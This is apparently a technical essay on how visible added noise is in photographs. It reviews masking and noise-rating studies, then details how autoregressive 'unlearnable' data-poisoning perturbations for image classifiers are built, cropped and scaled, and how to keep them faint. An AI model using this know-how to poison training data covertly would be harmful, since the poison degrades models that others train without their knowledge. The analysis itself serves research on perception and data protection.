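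The formula comes from the photographs. Sebastian and colleagues calculated how strongly a filter shaped like the target would respond to each patch, and how much these responses varied among patches with the same three properties. A target has to stand out from that variation to be seen. Multiplying the variation by a single constant predicted the human thresholds, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured values.

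In a further experiment, the contrast and similarity of the background changed at random from trial to trial, and observers did about as well as before. A viewer who compared the filter's raw response with a fixed standard should have become less accurate, because busy patches produce strong responses even without a target. Dividing the response by luminance, contrast and similarity makes a fixed standard work again, and Sebastian and colleagues argue that divisive normalisation evolved for this reason.

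Thresholds rose in proportion to contrast in Sebastian and colleagues' study, but in the worked example, doubling the texture from 10 to 20 raised the threshold by only 40%. Familiarity with the background may explain the difference, because observers in the study never had the chance to learn one. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment by Swift and Smith in which thresholds grew as about the 0.65 power of the background's contrast once observers had learned the background.

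The luminance result applies to the light a screen emits rather than to pixel values. On a typical screen, changing a pixel value by 4.6 steps alters the light by about 16% at a value of 64 but by only 5% at 192. Other things being equal, the same pixel change should be about three times as far above threshold in the darker area. The rule fails in very dark areas, where reflections from the room and the eye's own limits become the main limits on visibility.

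### When resemblance makes a pattern easier to see

Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, appeared to find the opposite. They added small edge-like patterns to one of two photographs, and three observers, all co-authors, had to identify the altered one. Patterns that followed the photograph's own contours were easier to detect than patterns taken from another photograph.

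Rideaux and colleagues explained why with a second experiment. When the light side of the pattern fell on the light side of a contour, the pattern strengthened the contour, and observers detected the pattern well. When they swapped the pattern's light and dark sides, the pattern weakened the contour, and accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Sebastian and colleagues' measure ignores the positions of light and dark, so it gave both versions the same similarity to the background, about 0.7.

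Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, found in one experiment that thresholds were higher when the target and background had similar spectra, but fell as the light and dark parts of the two lined up. A perturbation that ignores the picture's contours will strengthen some and weaken others, so on average a similar spectrum should still help to hide it. But viewers may notice an attack that sharpens existing edges, even without the original for comparison.

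### Why correlated noise can look like texture

Photographs of natural scenes contain far more coarse detail than fine detail. Their power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. White noise has neither property. Vision researchers use noise with a falling spectrum as a stand-in for natural backgrounds. For example, *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* describes its 1/f² noise as "naturalistic".

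An octave is a range of frequencies in which the highest is twice the lowest. In two dimensions, the number of waves in an octave grows as f². When the power of each wave falls as 1/f², the two factors cancel, and every octave has the same energy. In white noise, each octave has four times the energy of the one below, so the finest octave holds three quarters of the total.

For example, a photograph 256 pixels across might have pixel values that vary by 50 steps RMS, with added noise of 4.6 steps RMS. The range from 1 to 128 cycles per picture spans seven octaves. With the photograph's variance split equally among them, each octave has 50/√7 = 18.9 steps RMS.

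| | White noise | 1/f² noise |
|---|---|---|
| RMS size in the finest octave, in steps | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| As a share of the photograph's | 21% | 9% |
| RMS size in the coarsest octave, in steps | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| As a share of the photograph's | 0.3% | 9% |

White noise puts most of its energy at fine scales, where the photograph masks it least. Noise with the same spectrum as the photograph has the same strength relative to it at every scale, so its energy isn't concentrated where masking is weakest.

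On plain areas, matching the noise's spectrum to the picture's makes the noise easier to see, because it moves energy from the finest detail to medium scales, where people are more sensitive to patterns. At 30 pixels per degree, the formula for visible energy gives 1/f² noise about 1.2 times the visible energy of white noise with Ahumada and Watson's curve, and more than twice as much with castleCSF. Noise that matches the picture's spectrum may therefore be harder to see than white noise in foliage but easier to see in the sky. How the two effects balance on real photographs has to be measured directly.

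Some correlated patterns don't resemble photographs. The smooth autoregressive row with φ = 0.9 has an excess of coarse detail, as a photograph does, but the rapidly alternating row with φ = −0.9 lacks it. Blur in the eye may still hide the alternating row, but natural texture won't hide it by resembling it.

### What a matching spectrum leaves out

A spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. At an edge, waves of many frequencies change from dark to light in the same place. In Gaussian noise, the waves line up only by chance, so noise with exactly the same spectrum as a photograph looks like clouds or marble, without objects or outlines.

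Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013), in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics of Natural Images?*, tested how easily people notice the image statistics that a mathematical model fails to capture. They cut patches a few pixels wide from photographs and arranged 64 of them in a square. Beside it they placed a square of 64 artificial patches that matched the real ones in the statistics the model captured. They enlarged both squares on the screen and asked people to choose the natural one, telling them after each trial whether they were right.

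When the model captured only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which is equivalent to matching the spectrum, the 16 observers were right 96% of the time. Patches from models that captured more of the structure were harder to tell from natural ones. With the best model, another group of 12 observers was at chance for the smallest patches but right 74% of the time for the largest.

When Gerhard and colleagues shuffled the pixels in natural patches and in patches from the simplest model, destroying all shapes, three observers still recognised the natural set almost every time, so shapes were not the main clue for that model. Natural scenes mix nearly uniform patches with busy ones, while the simplest model's patches all had much the same contrast. In another experiment with nine observers, the researchers gave the artificial patches the same variation in contrast as the natural ones.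 Accuracy then fell to an average of 74% for three of the four models tested and to 62% for the other, so shape also mattered.

In *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (2020) examined which local regularities people can see. They built textures from black, grey and white squares and controlled how often each arrangement occurred in two-by-two blocks. Observers had 120 milliseconds to find a strip of such a texture in white noise, or a strip of white noise in the texture.

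People were sensitive to correlations between pairs of squares. For most regularities involving three or four squares, they performed so poorly that Tesileanu and colleagues could not measure reliable thresholds. The regularities that vary most from one natural scene to another were the easiest to see. A prediction based on that variation, with a single scaling factor, matched half of the 311 measured thresholds to within 13%.

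This is consistent with the results of Gerhard and colleagues, whose observers had other clues. Tesileanu and colleagues removed differences in overall contrast and used only very small blocks, so their textures lacked a photograph's mix of low-contrast and high-contrast areas and its long contours. Together, the two studies suggest that noise with the right pairwise correlations could pass for a fine, even, irregular surface such as sand. It would imitate bark, cloth folds or leaves poorly, because they have contours and uneven contrast.

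The first result also means that correlated noise can be hard to hide. People most easily tell a texture from white noise by its pairwise correlations, so the structure of a correlated perturbation can make it visible if nothing in the picture masks it.

### Sky, skin and walls

A photograph's spectrum is an average over the whole frame. A street scene may have the typical 1/f² spectrum because of its trees and shopfronts, even though a third of it is clear sky. Noise with a matching spectrum and uniform strength also covers the sky, which has almost no texture for the noise to resemble. Sebastian and colleagues' formula gives a sixfold difference in threshold between contrasts of 0.29 and 0.06, and a clear sky or a painted wall can have even less contrast. The formula does not extend to such areas, because at very low contrast it would predict perfect detection. In practice, the visual system's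 own noise limits detection, and thresholds level off at those for a plain background.

Their observers also knew where the target would appear if there was one. Someone inspecting a whole picture can look anywhere, and has to see the pattern in only one place to detect it. Whether a uniform perturbation stays hidden therefore depends largely on the least textured area. In a portrait against a hedge, the perturbation may be invisible in the leaves but will still show on the forehead.

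*Visual masking in natural scenes* confirms that thresholds vary from patch to patch within a single photograph, which is why some attacks adjust their strength to the local texture. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* found that thresholds for colour distortions are also related to how varied and full of edges the area is.

Textured areas differ in which patterns they can hide. Fine horizontal stripes are harder to see on window blinds than on a picket fence, and neither surface hides broad blotches well. A pattern with one fixed structure therefore cannot resemble every surface in a picture or across a collection of pictures.

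### A pattern people see but accept

People may also see a perturbation but mistake it for part of the scene. Coarse, irregular blotches on a smooth wall, for example, may look like rough plaster. The blotches are above their detection threshold, so masking has not hidden them, but a viewer who never saw the original image has no reason to suspect them.

Watson and colleagues, and Sebastian and colleagues, measured whether people could detect an added pattern, while Gerhard and colleagues measured whether artificial patches could pass for natural ones. None of the three studies tested whether people mistake a visible perturbation for the surface of an object, and their results don't establish whether people do.

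White noise can be plausible too, because it looks like the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. Grain normally covers the whole frame, so viewers expect it on every surface. But a weave or a mottled pattern belongs to a particular surface. If a weave continues unchanged from a coat onto the wearer's face and the wall behind, it no longer looks like cloth.

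## Experiments comparing white and correlated noise of equal energy

Correlated noise is not generally harder to see than white noise of the same energy. In comparisons on real pictures, people saw noise more easily, or disliked it more, when its energy was concentrated at medium scales, and found it harder to detect when the energy was concentrated in fine detail. The size of the difference also depends on the picture.

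Most of this evidence comes from work on cameras, compression and watermarking. Some experiments measured the faintest noise people could detect, while others asked people to judge pictures in which the noise was often plainly visible.

### Detection thresholds on photographs

Winkler and Süsstrunk (*Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, 2004) measured how strong noise must be before people can see it on a picture. They cut grey-scale squares of 400 × 400 pixels from existing image collections, choosing flat areas, complex textures, strong contours and faces. They also included a square of uniform grey for comparison. Thirteen observers took part, though not all saw every picture. They sat in an otherwise dark room, 50 centimetres from a calibrated monitor. At that distance the display had 30 pixels per degree of visual angle, as in the earlier monitor examples.

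All the noise started as white Gaussian noise. In two conditions, a filter kept only one band of its spectrum, 5 to 10 cycles per degree in one condition and 10 to 20 in the other. On this screen, cycles in the lower band are three to six pixels long, and those in the upper band are shorter than three pixels. Filtering makes neighbouring values depend on each other, so both filtered versions are correlated noise. The noise was strongest at the centre of the picture and faded outwards along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3 degrees, so that no visible border would reveal it. White noise also appeared in a patch twice as wide.

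On each trial, observers saw two copies of a picture, one above the other, and had to say which contained the noise. The original stayed on the screen beside the copies, and observers had no time limit. The program made the noise weaker until the observer made a mistake, then halved the size of its steps and made the noise stronger again. It continued until the steps were very small, which took about two minutes per picture.

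Observers could also answer "don't know", which the program treated as a mistake. In a strict two-alternative forced choice, everyone has to guess, so caution doesn't make a person appear less sensitive. The extra option saves time but gives cautious people higher thresholds. This bias should matter less when comparing kinds of noise, as long as each observer is equally cautious with all of them.

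Observers needed less energy to detect medium-scale noise (the 5–10 band) than white noise, and more energy to detect fine noise (the 10–20 band). At equal energy, medium-scale noise is therefore easier to see than white noise, and fine noise is harder.

Winkler and Süsstrunk attribute both results to the eye's contrast sensitivity, and the formula for visible energy supports this explanation. With Ahumada and Watson's curve, noise in the 5–10 band has about 1.7 times the visible energy of white noise with the same total energy, while noise in the 10–20 band has about a third.

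The researchers tested white noise and filtered noise in separate experiments, so differences between the groups of observers could have affected the comparison. They tested both filtered bands in the same experiment, so the difference between those bands is more reliable. Neither band was coarse noise, which the sensitivity curve also predicts will be hard to see if its cycles are long enough. The researchers also didn't match the noise to the spectrum of each photograph, so the experiment doesn't test whether 1/f² noise is harder to see in foliage than white noise.

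### The flattest patch in the noisy area

The wide patch of white noise needed more total energy than the narrow patch to reach threshold, which means total energy alone did not determine whether people saw the noise. Observers said they looked for particular spots where the noise was easiest to see, so the energy elsewhere did little to help them.

Winkler and Süsstrunk based a simple model on this remark. They slid a small square across the central part of the picture, calculated the standard deviation of the pixel values inside it at each position, and kept the lowest value. For filtered noise, they first passed the picture through the same filter, so that the standard deviation reflected only detail in the same band as the noise. They then plotted the noise strength at threshold against the lowest standard deviation, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line.

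For the narrow patch of white noise, the correlation between the two was 95%. The model worked best with squares at least 9 pixels wide, or 0.3 degrees on this screen. Measures of the whole picture, such as its total energy, did not usefully predict thresholds. This supports the earlier point that whether a uniform perturbation stays hidden depends largely on the least textured area.

The slope of the line, b, shows how strongly the picture's activity raises the threshold, which is proportional to the activity to the power b. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the threshold rises when the activity increases tenfold.

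| Noise | Energy needed, compared with narrow white noise | Correlation | Slope | Rise in threshold strength for ten times the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, narrow patch | Same | 95% | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| White, wide patch | More | 93% | 0.67 | 4.7 times |
| 5–10 cycles per degree | Less | 86% | 0.69 | 4.9 times |
| 10–20 cycles per degree | More | 87% | 0.46 | 2.9 times |

Texture hides medium-scale noise more effectively than it hides fine noise. If activity rises tenfold in both bands, the threshold rises by a factor of 4.9 for medium-scale noise and 2.9 for fine noise, so the ratio of the fine threshold to the medium-scale one falls by about 40%. Fine noise therefore has its greatest advantage over medium-scale noise in smooth areas. The slopes are uncertain because the set contained few highly textured pictures, and those few strongly influence the fitted lines.

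Every kind of noise had its lowest threshold on uniform grey, so none of the photographs made the noise easier to see, although faint backgrounds can do this in experiments with gratings. Winkler and Süsstrunk suggest that the photographs may not have been similar enough to the noise, but think it more likely that none had faint enough texture.

### Ratings at equal PSNR

Much more data comes from two image databases made for testing quality metrics. For *TID2008*, Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues distorted 25 colour pictures in 17 ways each, such as blur, compression and several kinds of noise. For *Image database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015) extended the collection to 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, producing 3,000 distorted pictures. For nearly every kind of distortion, they set the strength to give a PSNR close to 33, 30, 27, 24 or 21 decibels. The RMS change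 is 5.7 brightness steps at 33 decibels and 23 at 21 decibels, compared with 4.6 for the autoregressive poisons described earlier.

In each session, a participant saw pairs of distorted versions of one picture, with the original below, and chose the version in each pair that differed less from the original. Each of the 120 versions appeared in nine comparisons. After a few largely random rounds, versions with similar numbers of wins were paired, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. A version's score is its average number of wins, from 0 to 9.

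The scores use 971 of the 985 experiments reported in the abstract of the 2015 paper. Ponomarenko, Ieremeiev and colleagues explain in *Color Image Database TID2013* that they rejected the other 14 as abnormal. The 971 experiments produced 524,340 judgements from people in five countries. Scores from Ukraine, where all experiments took place in a laboratory, had a rank correlation of 0.955 with scores from the other countries, where most people took part online.

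The next table gives scores for only the first of the 25 pictures. They come from the data file, as listed in Hugging Face's *TID2013 Image Quality Assessment Dataset*. The listing doesn't name the distortions, so the table's labels are correct only if it follows the database's own numbering.

| Kind of noise | 33 dB | 30 dB | 27 dB | 24 dB | 21 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.51 | 5.57 | 4.94 | 4.38 | 3.86 |
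| Spatially correlated | 4.77 | 4.27 | 3.70 | 3.19 | 2.71 |
| Masked | 5.97 | 5.76 | 5.27 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| High-frequency | 5.92 | 5.70 | 5.08 | 4.14 | 3.14 |
| Non-eccentricity | 5.69 | 6.05 | 5.76 | 5.56 | 4.47 |
| Comfort | 5.86 | 5.83 | 6.03 | 5.08 | 4.33 |

The "spatially correlated" noise in the database is low-pass noise, which contains mostly coarse detail. It resembles the noise that digital cameras produce when they fill in missing colour values from neighbouring pixels. On this picture, it scored lower than white noise at every level. At 33 and 30 decibels, it scored no higher than white noise with four times its energy.

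The database's web page, *Tampere Image Database 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, reports a mean squared error of 0.018 for each score. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 for one score and about 0.19 for the difference between two. White and correlated noise differ by much more than this, 0.74 at 33 decibels and 1.30 at 30 decibels. Masked and high-frequency noise score about 0.4 above white noise at 33 decibels, but at 30 decibels their lead is no larger than the typical error of a difference.

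The result for correlated noise extends beyond this picture. Ponomarenko and colleagues conclude from their experience with the earlier database that, at equal PSNR, spatially correlated noise and quantisation noise are the most annoying of the distortions common in practice. People's judgements of correlated noise also varied less than their judgements of nearly every other distortion in the 2013 set.

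The visibility of quantisation noise, which appears when an image has too few brightness levels, depends greatly on the background. In two examples from Ponomarenko and colleagues, both with a PSNR of about 24 decibels, the noise is nearly unnoticeable in a highly textured picture but very noticeable in one with little texture.

We can't tell from the database which spatial frequencies, in cycles per degree, lower the scores, because participants used different monitors and chose a comfortable viewing distance. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2018) point out in *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset* that averaging tournament votes differs from the usual way of turning paired comparisons into a scale. A gap of one point need not mean the same visible difference everywhere, so the order of the scores is more informative than the size of the gaps.

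### Replacing texture with similar texture

Two distortions in the database test whether people notice when one piece of texture replaces another. The replacement can change every pixel by a large amount and still leave the surface looking much the same.

Suppose the brightness of a patch of sand varies irregularly by 50 steps RMS. Replacing it with an independent sample of the same sand changes the pixels by 50 × √2 ≈ 71 steps RMS, a PSNR of only 11 decibels. Anyone comparing individual grains would find differences everywhere, but a casual viewer would see sand in both pictures.

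The database's "non-eccentricity" noise works this way. The name refers to distortions that don't stand out from their surroundings, not to distance from the point of gaze. The researchers copied a random block of 15 × 15 pixels over another block a few pixels away, and repeated this until the picture reached the required PSNR. Ponomarenko and colleagues remark that even finding the altered blocks is difficult without the original.

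In the first picture, this distortion scored about as well at 24 decibels as white noise did at 33, despite having eight times the energy. It succeeds partly because it adapts to the picture without any model of vision. A block of sky usually lands on sky and changes almost nothing, while a block of gravel lands on gravel.

Copying fails where neighbouring blocks do not match, because a misplaced piece of an outline is much easier to notice than a misplaced grain of sand. Ponomarenko and colleagues give an example from the database's one artificial picture, where the copied blocks are conspicuous and people preferred a blurred version.

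"Comfort" noise keeps texture in place but reverses its light and dark parts. The researchers compress a picture Y to get a smoother version Yᵣ, and treat the detail lost in compression, Y − Yᵣ, as an estimate of the picture's noise. They then subtract this detail from the smooth version instead of adding it back:

Y′ = Yᵣ − (Y − Yᵣ) = 2Yᵣ − Y

The perturbation is therefore δ = Y′ − Y = −2(Y − Yᵣ), or minus twice the lost detail. Its RMS size is twice the error of ordinary compression, so the PSNR is 6 decibels lower. The reversed detail has the same power spectrum as the original detail, because changing a pattern's sign doesn't alter the strength of its waves.

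If the detail is irregular grain, viewers have little reason to prefer one version to the other. Ponomarenko and colleagues argue that the particular sample of noise in a picture hardly matters to human vision. They illustrate comfort noise with distorted pictures at 15.4 and 9.9 decibels, with RMS changes of 43 and 82 brightness steps.

Most of the database's photographs contain too little noise-like texture for this to work at high noise levels. Ponomarenko and colleagues therefore regard only the 33 and 30 decibel versions as true comfort noise. At stronger levels, the compression also removes parts of objects, and reversing those parts damages the picture's content. In the first picture, the score held up at 27 decibels but fell at 24.

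Both methods are more favourable to texture than an ordinary additive perturbation, because they replace what is already there and so keep the amount of texture in an area about the same. Adding an independent pattern increases the variation in every area, and the increase is proportionally largest where the picture was smooth. High scores for texture replacement are therefore weak evidence that added texture-like noise will be hard to see.

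### Correlated noise in videos

In *A No-reference Perceptual Quality Metric for Videos Distorted by Spatially Correlated Noise*, Google researchers Chen, Izadi and Kokaram (2016) used noise that is mathematically closer to autoregressive perturbations. They first examined 46,000 videos uploaded to YouTube. They treated the remaining variation in flat areas as noise and fitted a model in which each pixel's noise is a weighted sum of nearby noise values plus a fresh Gaussian term. The sum uses only noise values from pixels that come earlier in the scan, left to right and top to bottom.

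A neighbourhood reaching four pixels in each direction was enough for all the videos, which gives the model 40 weights. Many videos had weights well above zero, so their noise wasn't white. Some of this correlation may come from picture texture that the method misclassified as noise.

Chen and colleagues infer that noise values more than four pixels apart are uncorrelated, but this doesn't follow from the model. In the simple autoregressive row with φ = 0.9, each value depends directly on only one neighbour, yet values ten pixels apart have a correlation of 0.35.

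They sorted the fitted weights into ten groups and used the least and most correlated groups, along with a point halfway between them, to generate new noise. They added it to six clean ten-second clips at four strengths and selected 54 of the resulting versions. Twenty-eight people watched each noisy clip beside its original on a 55-inch television and rated its quality. Average ratings fell as the correlation increased:

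| Correlation of the noise | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Low | 76.1 |
| Medium | 70.9 |
| High | 68.7 |

This result agrees in direction with the image databases but is weaker evidence about equal-energy noise. The "low" group is not white noise, and the paper doesn't report whether the three groups had the same noise power. If the fresh random term has a fixed variance, stronger correlation raises the total variance. In the simple row, the total variance is 5.3 times as large at φ = 0.9 as at φ = 0. Some of the fall in ratings could therefore come from the noise being stronger rather than from its structure.

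The viewing distance also made fine noise harder to see. Participants sat two metres from a screen 3,840 pixels wide, or about 110 pixels per degree, which is beyond the average visual limit of 94 that Ashraf and colleagues measured. If each video pixel filled one screen pixel, the finest part of the noise was too fine for most viewers to see, and making the noise coarser moved energy into the visible range. Someone sitting much closer might rank the same clips differently.

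Noise power alone had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the ratings. The video's content explained some of the remaining variation. Clips with complex texture or motion, such as a beach filmed from an aeroplane, received better ratings, while a dark scene of a man talking received worse ones. The noise-to-video power ratio at medium frequencies, adjusted for brightness, correlated much more strongly with the ratings, at above 0.9. For the part of the noise that doesn't change between frames, the most useful frequencies had cycles four to eight pixels long.

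### Why thresholds and ratings can disagree

A quality rating, unlike a detection threshold, describes how much a pattern bothers people or how different it makes the picture look, and it can apply to noise far above threshold. Patterns that are harder to detect often get better ratings, but a pattern that is hard to detect when weak can be more objectionable than others when strong.

On the first picture of the 2013 database, high-frequency noise scored better than white noise at 33 decibels (5.92 to 5.51) but worse at 21 decibels (3.14 to 3.86). The gap at 21 decibels is nearly four times its typical error, although the result concerns only one picture. High-frequency noise may be hard to see when it is weak but form a harsh, obvious pattern once it is strong enough.

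Ratings of mild distortions can be a poor measure of visibility. Many of the best-rated pictures in the database have practically invisible distortions, and Ponomarenko and colleagues think that participants guessed when comparing two of them. For the first picture, white noise scored about the same at 30 decibels as at 33, even though the noise at 30 decibels had twice the energy. Similar scores for two faint distortions may mean that people saw neither, or that they saw both and had no preference.

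If an owner adds a perturbation near 35 decibels, thresholds are a better guide than ratings to whether a careful viewer can find it beside the original. Ratings become more useful as the perturbation gets stronger. Medium-scale noise did worse than white noise in Winkler and Süsstrunk's threshold experiment, and low-pass noise did worse in the databases' ratings, so making a pattern smoother is a risky way to hide it at ordinary viewing distances. Shifting the same energy into finer detail is more promising near threshold, as long as nobody enlarges the picture.

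## How autoregressive perturbations are generated, cropped and scaled

In an autoregressive (AR) perturbation, each pixel is computed from its neighbours using a set of weights, which determine whether the pattern is mostly fine detail or broader blotches. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew these weights at random and kept the sets that gave stable, distinct patterns, without selecting for low visibility. A pattern's visibility therefore depends on which weights they happened to find and how they cropped and scaled the result.

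### Growing a pattern from random edges

The method fills one colour channel at a time. It first draws independent Gaussian values for the top two rows and the two leftmost columns, which together form the start signal. It then places a window of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner. Eight of the nine pixels already have values, and the method computes the ninth, at the bottom right, as a weighted sum of the other eight. With r for the row and c for the column,

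x(r, c) = β₈·x(r−2, c−2) + β₇·x(r−2, c−1) + β₆·x(r−2, c) + β₅·x(r−1, c−2) + β₄·x(r−1, c−1) + β₃·x(r−1, c) + β₂·x(r, c−2) + β₁·x(r, c−1)

The window then moves one pixel to the right, and at the end of a row it starts again one row down.

The paper lists the weights the researchers used for ten-class data sets such as CIFAR-10. These are the ones for the first channel of the first class:

| | Two columns left | One column left | Same column |
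|---|---|---|---|
| Two rows up | 0.1585 | 0.2663 | 0.1764 |
| One row up | 0.0031 | −0.0237 | 0.3464 |
| Same row | 0.0140 | 0.0590 | (new pixel) |

Suppose the known values are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8 in the top row, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.4 in the middle row, and 0.2 and −0.7 in the bottom row. Multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives 0.325 for the new pixel.

The simple autoregressive row described earlier included a new random term at every step. This method adds none, so all the randomness comes from the start signal. The two random columns run down the whole left side, so new random values still enter the pattern with every row.

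All pictures in a class share three sets of weights, one per channel. Each picture has its own start signal, so the patterns have the same local texture but differ in detail. Averaging the pictures in a class does not reveal the AR perturbations, as it would if every picture carried an identical pattern. A start signal and its negative are equally likely, and the negative produces the same pattern with light and dark swapped, so the patterns cancel out over many pictures.

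### Choosing the weights

The researchers drew eight Gaussian numbers and divided them by their sum to get weights that added up to one. Such weights were much more likely to be stable than other random weights, and they let a flat patch reproduce its own value instead of fading. The researchers then generated patterns from three start signals and discarded the weights if the values diverged. Known conditions guarantee that an AR process converges, but processes chosen that way faded so quickly that most of the perturbation would have been zero.

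A final check rejected any new pattern that was too similar to one already accepted. The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor.

These rules still allow very different patterns, as two sets of weights from the paper show:

| | First class, first channel | Second class, first channel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Largest weight | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Negative weights | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
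| RMS size of the first computed pixel* | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Strength that alternating stripes keep from one column to the next | 37% | 90% |

*As a multiple of the start signal's RMS size.

The first computed pixel is a weighted sum of eight independent values of equal variance, so its RMS size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, times theirs. The first set of weights averages the inputs and gives a smaller value, while the second set amplifies them.

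The last row of the table concerns the finest vertical stripes, which alternate between light and dark from one column to the next. If a pattern doesn't change from row to row, we can add up the weights in each column of the window. Let s₂ be the sum for the column two to the left and s₁ the sum for the next one. Because all the weights add up to one, the rule for column n reduces to

zₙ = A·zₙ₋₁ + (1 − A)·zₙ₋₂, with A = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

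Two patterns satisfy this rule. One is constant, and the other changes sign at every column while its strength is multiplied by 1 − A. This factor is 0.37 for the first set and 0.90 for the second, so fine stripes vanish within a few pixels under the first set but keep about a third of their strength after ten pixels under the second.

This calculation doesn't give the full spectrum of either pattern, because other waves behave differently. It does show that AR perturbations have no single characteristic scale. Since the eye's sensitivity depends on scale, the perturbations for two classes in the same poisoned dataset may differ in visibility even though they have the same norm. The result of a visibility test on one class therefore may not apply to the others.

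### The filter that gives zero

Each set of weights has a matching 3 × 3 filter that cancels the pattern. The filter has the eight weights in their original positions and −1 in the position of the new pixel. It multiplies each value in any 3 × 3 window of the pattern by the filter value at the same position, then adds the products. The first eight products add up to the new pixel's value, because that is how the pixel was generated, and the −1 subtracts that value, leaving zero. In the example above, the result is 0.325 − 0.325 = 0.

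Multiplying the whole pattern by a constant leaves the result at zero. The filter's nine entries also add up to zero, so its output is zero in flat areas of a photograph. Adding the pattern to a photograph does not change the matching filter's output, but it generally changes the outputs of the filters for other classes.

Convolutional networks, the most common type of image classifier when the paper appeared, begin by sliding small filters over a picture, so a filter like this is well within what they can learn. To show how simple the task is, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand:

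1. Ten filters, one per class, scan a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, and the network sets negative responses to zero.
2. For each filter, the network keeps only the largest of its 900 responses.
3. It subtracts that number from one to get the score for the class.

The matching class scores one, and any other class scores less than one if its filters respond at all. The untrained network classified all 50,000 patterns correctly.

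Those patterns had no photographs underneath. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives better evidence that networks learn the patterns in poisoned pictures. The researchers trained a network on AR-poisoned data, then added the perturbations to randomly chosen pictures, including pictures the network had never seen. The network predicted the perturbation's class, rather than the picture's, 99.5% of the time.

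A follow-up by most of the same researchers, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), shows that this shortcut differs from those in other poisons. They trained a logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of pixel values, to tell the classes apart from the perturbations alone. It separated the perturbations of the other methods they tested almost perfectly but reached only 39.6% on AR perturbations, even on its own training data. This is because the start signal is symmetric, so every pixel averages zero in every class, and the class has to be identified from the relation between neighbouring pixels rather than the brightness of any one pixel.

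### Learnability and visibility

The filter works for a pattern of any strength and for any weights, whether they produce soft blotches or harsh stripes, so none of this makes AR perturbations hard to see. A network could learn an AR pattern that covered a picture in obvious checks just as easily as a faint one.

If networks learn a pattern easily, its maker can use a fainter version, so learnability helps to hide the pattern only indirectly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by halving the norm budget to ε = 0.5, which lowers the RMS size to 2.3 brightness steps and raises the PSNR to 40.9 decibels. Networks trained on the fainter AR poison still reached only 14.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 11.8% at the full budget. Halving the budget raised accuracy from 26.9% to 48.1% for error-minimising noise, which an optimiser shapes to make the training task look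 already solved. For white noise with one fixed sample per class, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 93.8%, about the same as with clean training data.

Halving a pattern's strength makes it harder to see, whatever its structure. An owner who wants a faint perturbation can gain more from reducing an AR pattern's strength than from relying on an untested assumption about its texture.

### What cropping removes

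For a 32 × 32 pixel picture, the method generates a 36 × 36 pattern and removes the first four rows and columns. For a 96 × 96 picture, it starts from 100 × 100. The first two rows and columns are the start signal. The method computes the next two directly from it, because the window for a pixel in the third or fourth row or column still reaches into the first two. From the fifth row and column onwards, all eight inputs to each pixel are computed values.

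Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried removing only the start signal, then the start signal plus further rows and columns. They report, without giving figures, that removing two extra rows and columns produced the most effective poison.

The paper remarks, without testing it, that cropped AR perturbations are less perceptible than uncropped ones. A reader could easily mistake this for a comparison with white noise of the same size. The checkered pattern behind the horse in the paper's close-up is still there after cropping.

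Cropping probably improves the poison because the start signal uses up part of the norm budget while carrying no information about the class. The matching filter can't explain the improvement, since every 3 × 3 window ends in a computed pixel even in an uncropped pattern, so the filter gives zero throughout.

### What scaling does

Cropping changes the kind of pattern that remains. The method then sets the perturbation's strength by multiplying all of it by one number, ε/‖δ‖₂, so that its l2 norm equals the budget exactly. For both picture sizes, this gives the RMS size of 4.6 brightness steps and the PSNR of 34.9 decibels calculated earlier.

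The method scales the three colour channels together, so a channel whose weights produce larger values gets a larger share of the budget. If the channels have RMS sizes of 1, 1 and 2 before scaling, they have sizes of 3.3, 3.3 and 6.5 steps after it. An uneven split like this may be why the pattern behind the horse looks blue.

The method then adds the perturbation to the picture and clamps any value below black or above full brightness. In a pure white area, clamping removes the brighter half of the pattern, which reduces the RMS size there from 4.6 to about 3.3 steps. The 34.9-decibel figure describes the perturbation before clamping, so the PSNR of the finished picture can be slightly higher.

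The paper normalises perturbations for display, which greatly exaggerates their strength, so the printed examples show a pattern's shape but not how visible it is.

### A border that uses up the budget

To see how cropping and scaling interact, suppose someone skips the cropping and grows the pattern directly at 32 × 32 pixels. The start signal then fills a border of 1,024 − 900 = 124 pixels, or 12% of the picture. Suppose also that the other 900 pixels have half the border's RMS size. This is plausible for some weights, since the first computed pixel in the first example above has the same ratio to the start signal.

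If the interior has an RMS size of a and the border 2a, the mean square over the whole picture is

(124·4a² + 900·a²) / 1,024 = 1.36a²

The RMS size of the whole is the square root of this, 1.17a. Scaling sets it to 4.6 steps, so a is 3.9.

| | Border | Interior | Whole picture | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cropped | 7.9 steps | 3.9 steps | 4.6 steps | 34.9 dB |
| Cropped, then scaled | None | 4.6 steps | 4.6 steps | 34.9 dB |

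Without cropping, 36% of the perturbation's energy is in the border, which makes up 12% of the pixels. Cropping removes this strip, but scaling then makes the perturbation 17% stronger in the rest of the picture, so the norm and the PSNR are the same with or without cropping.

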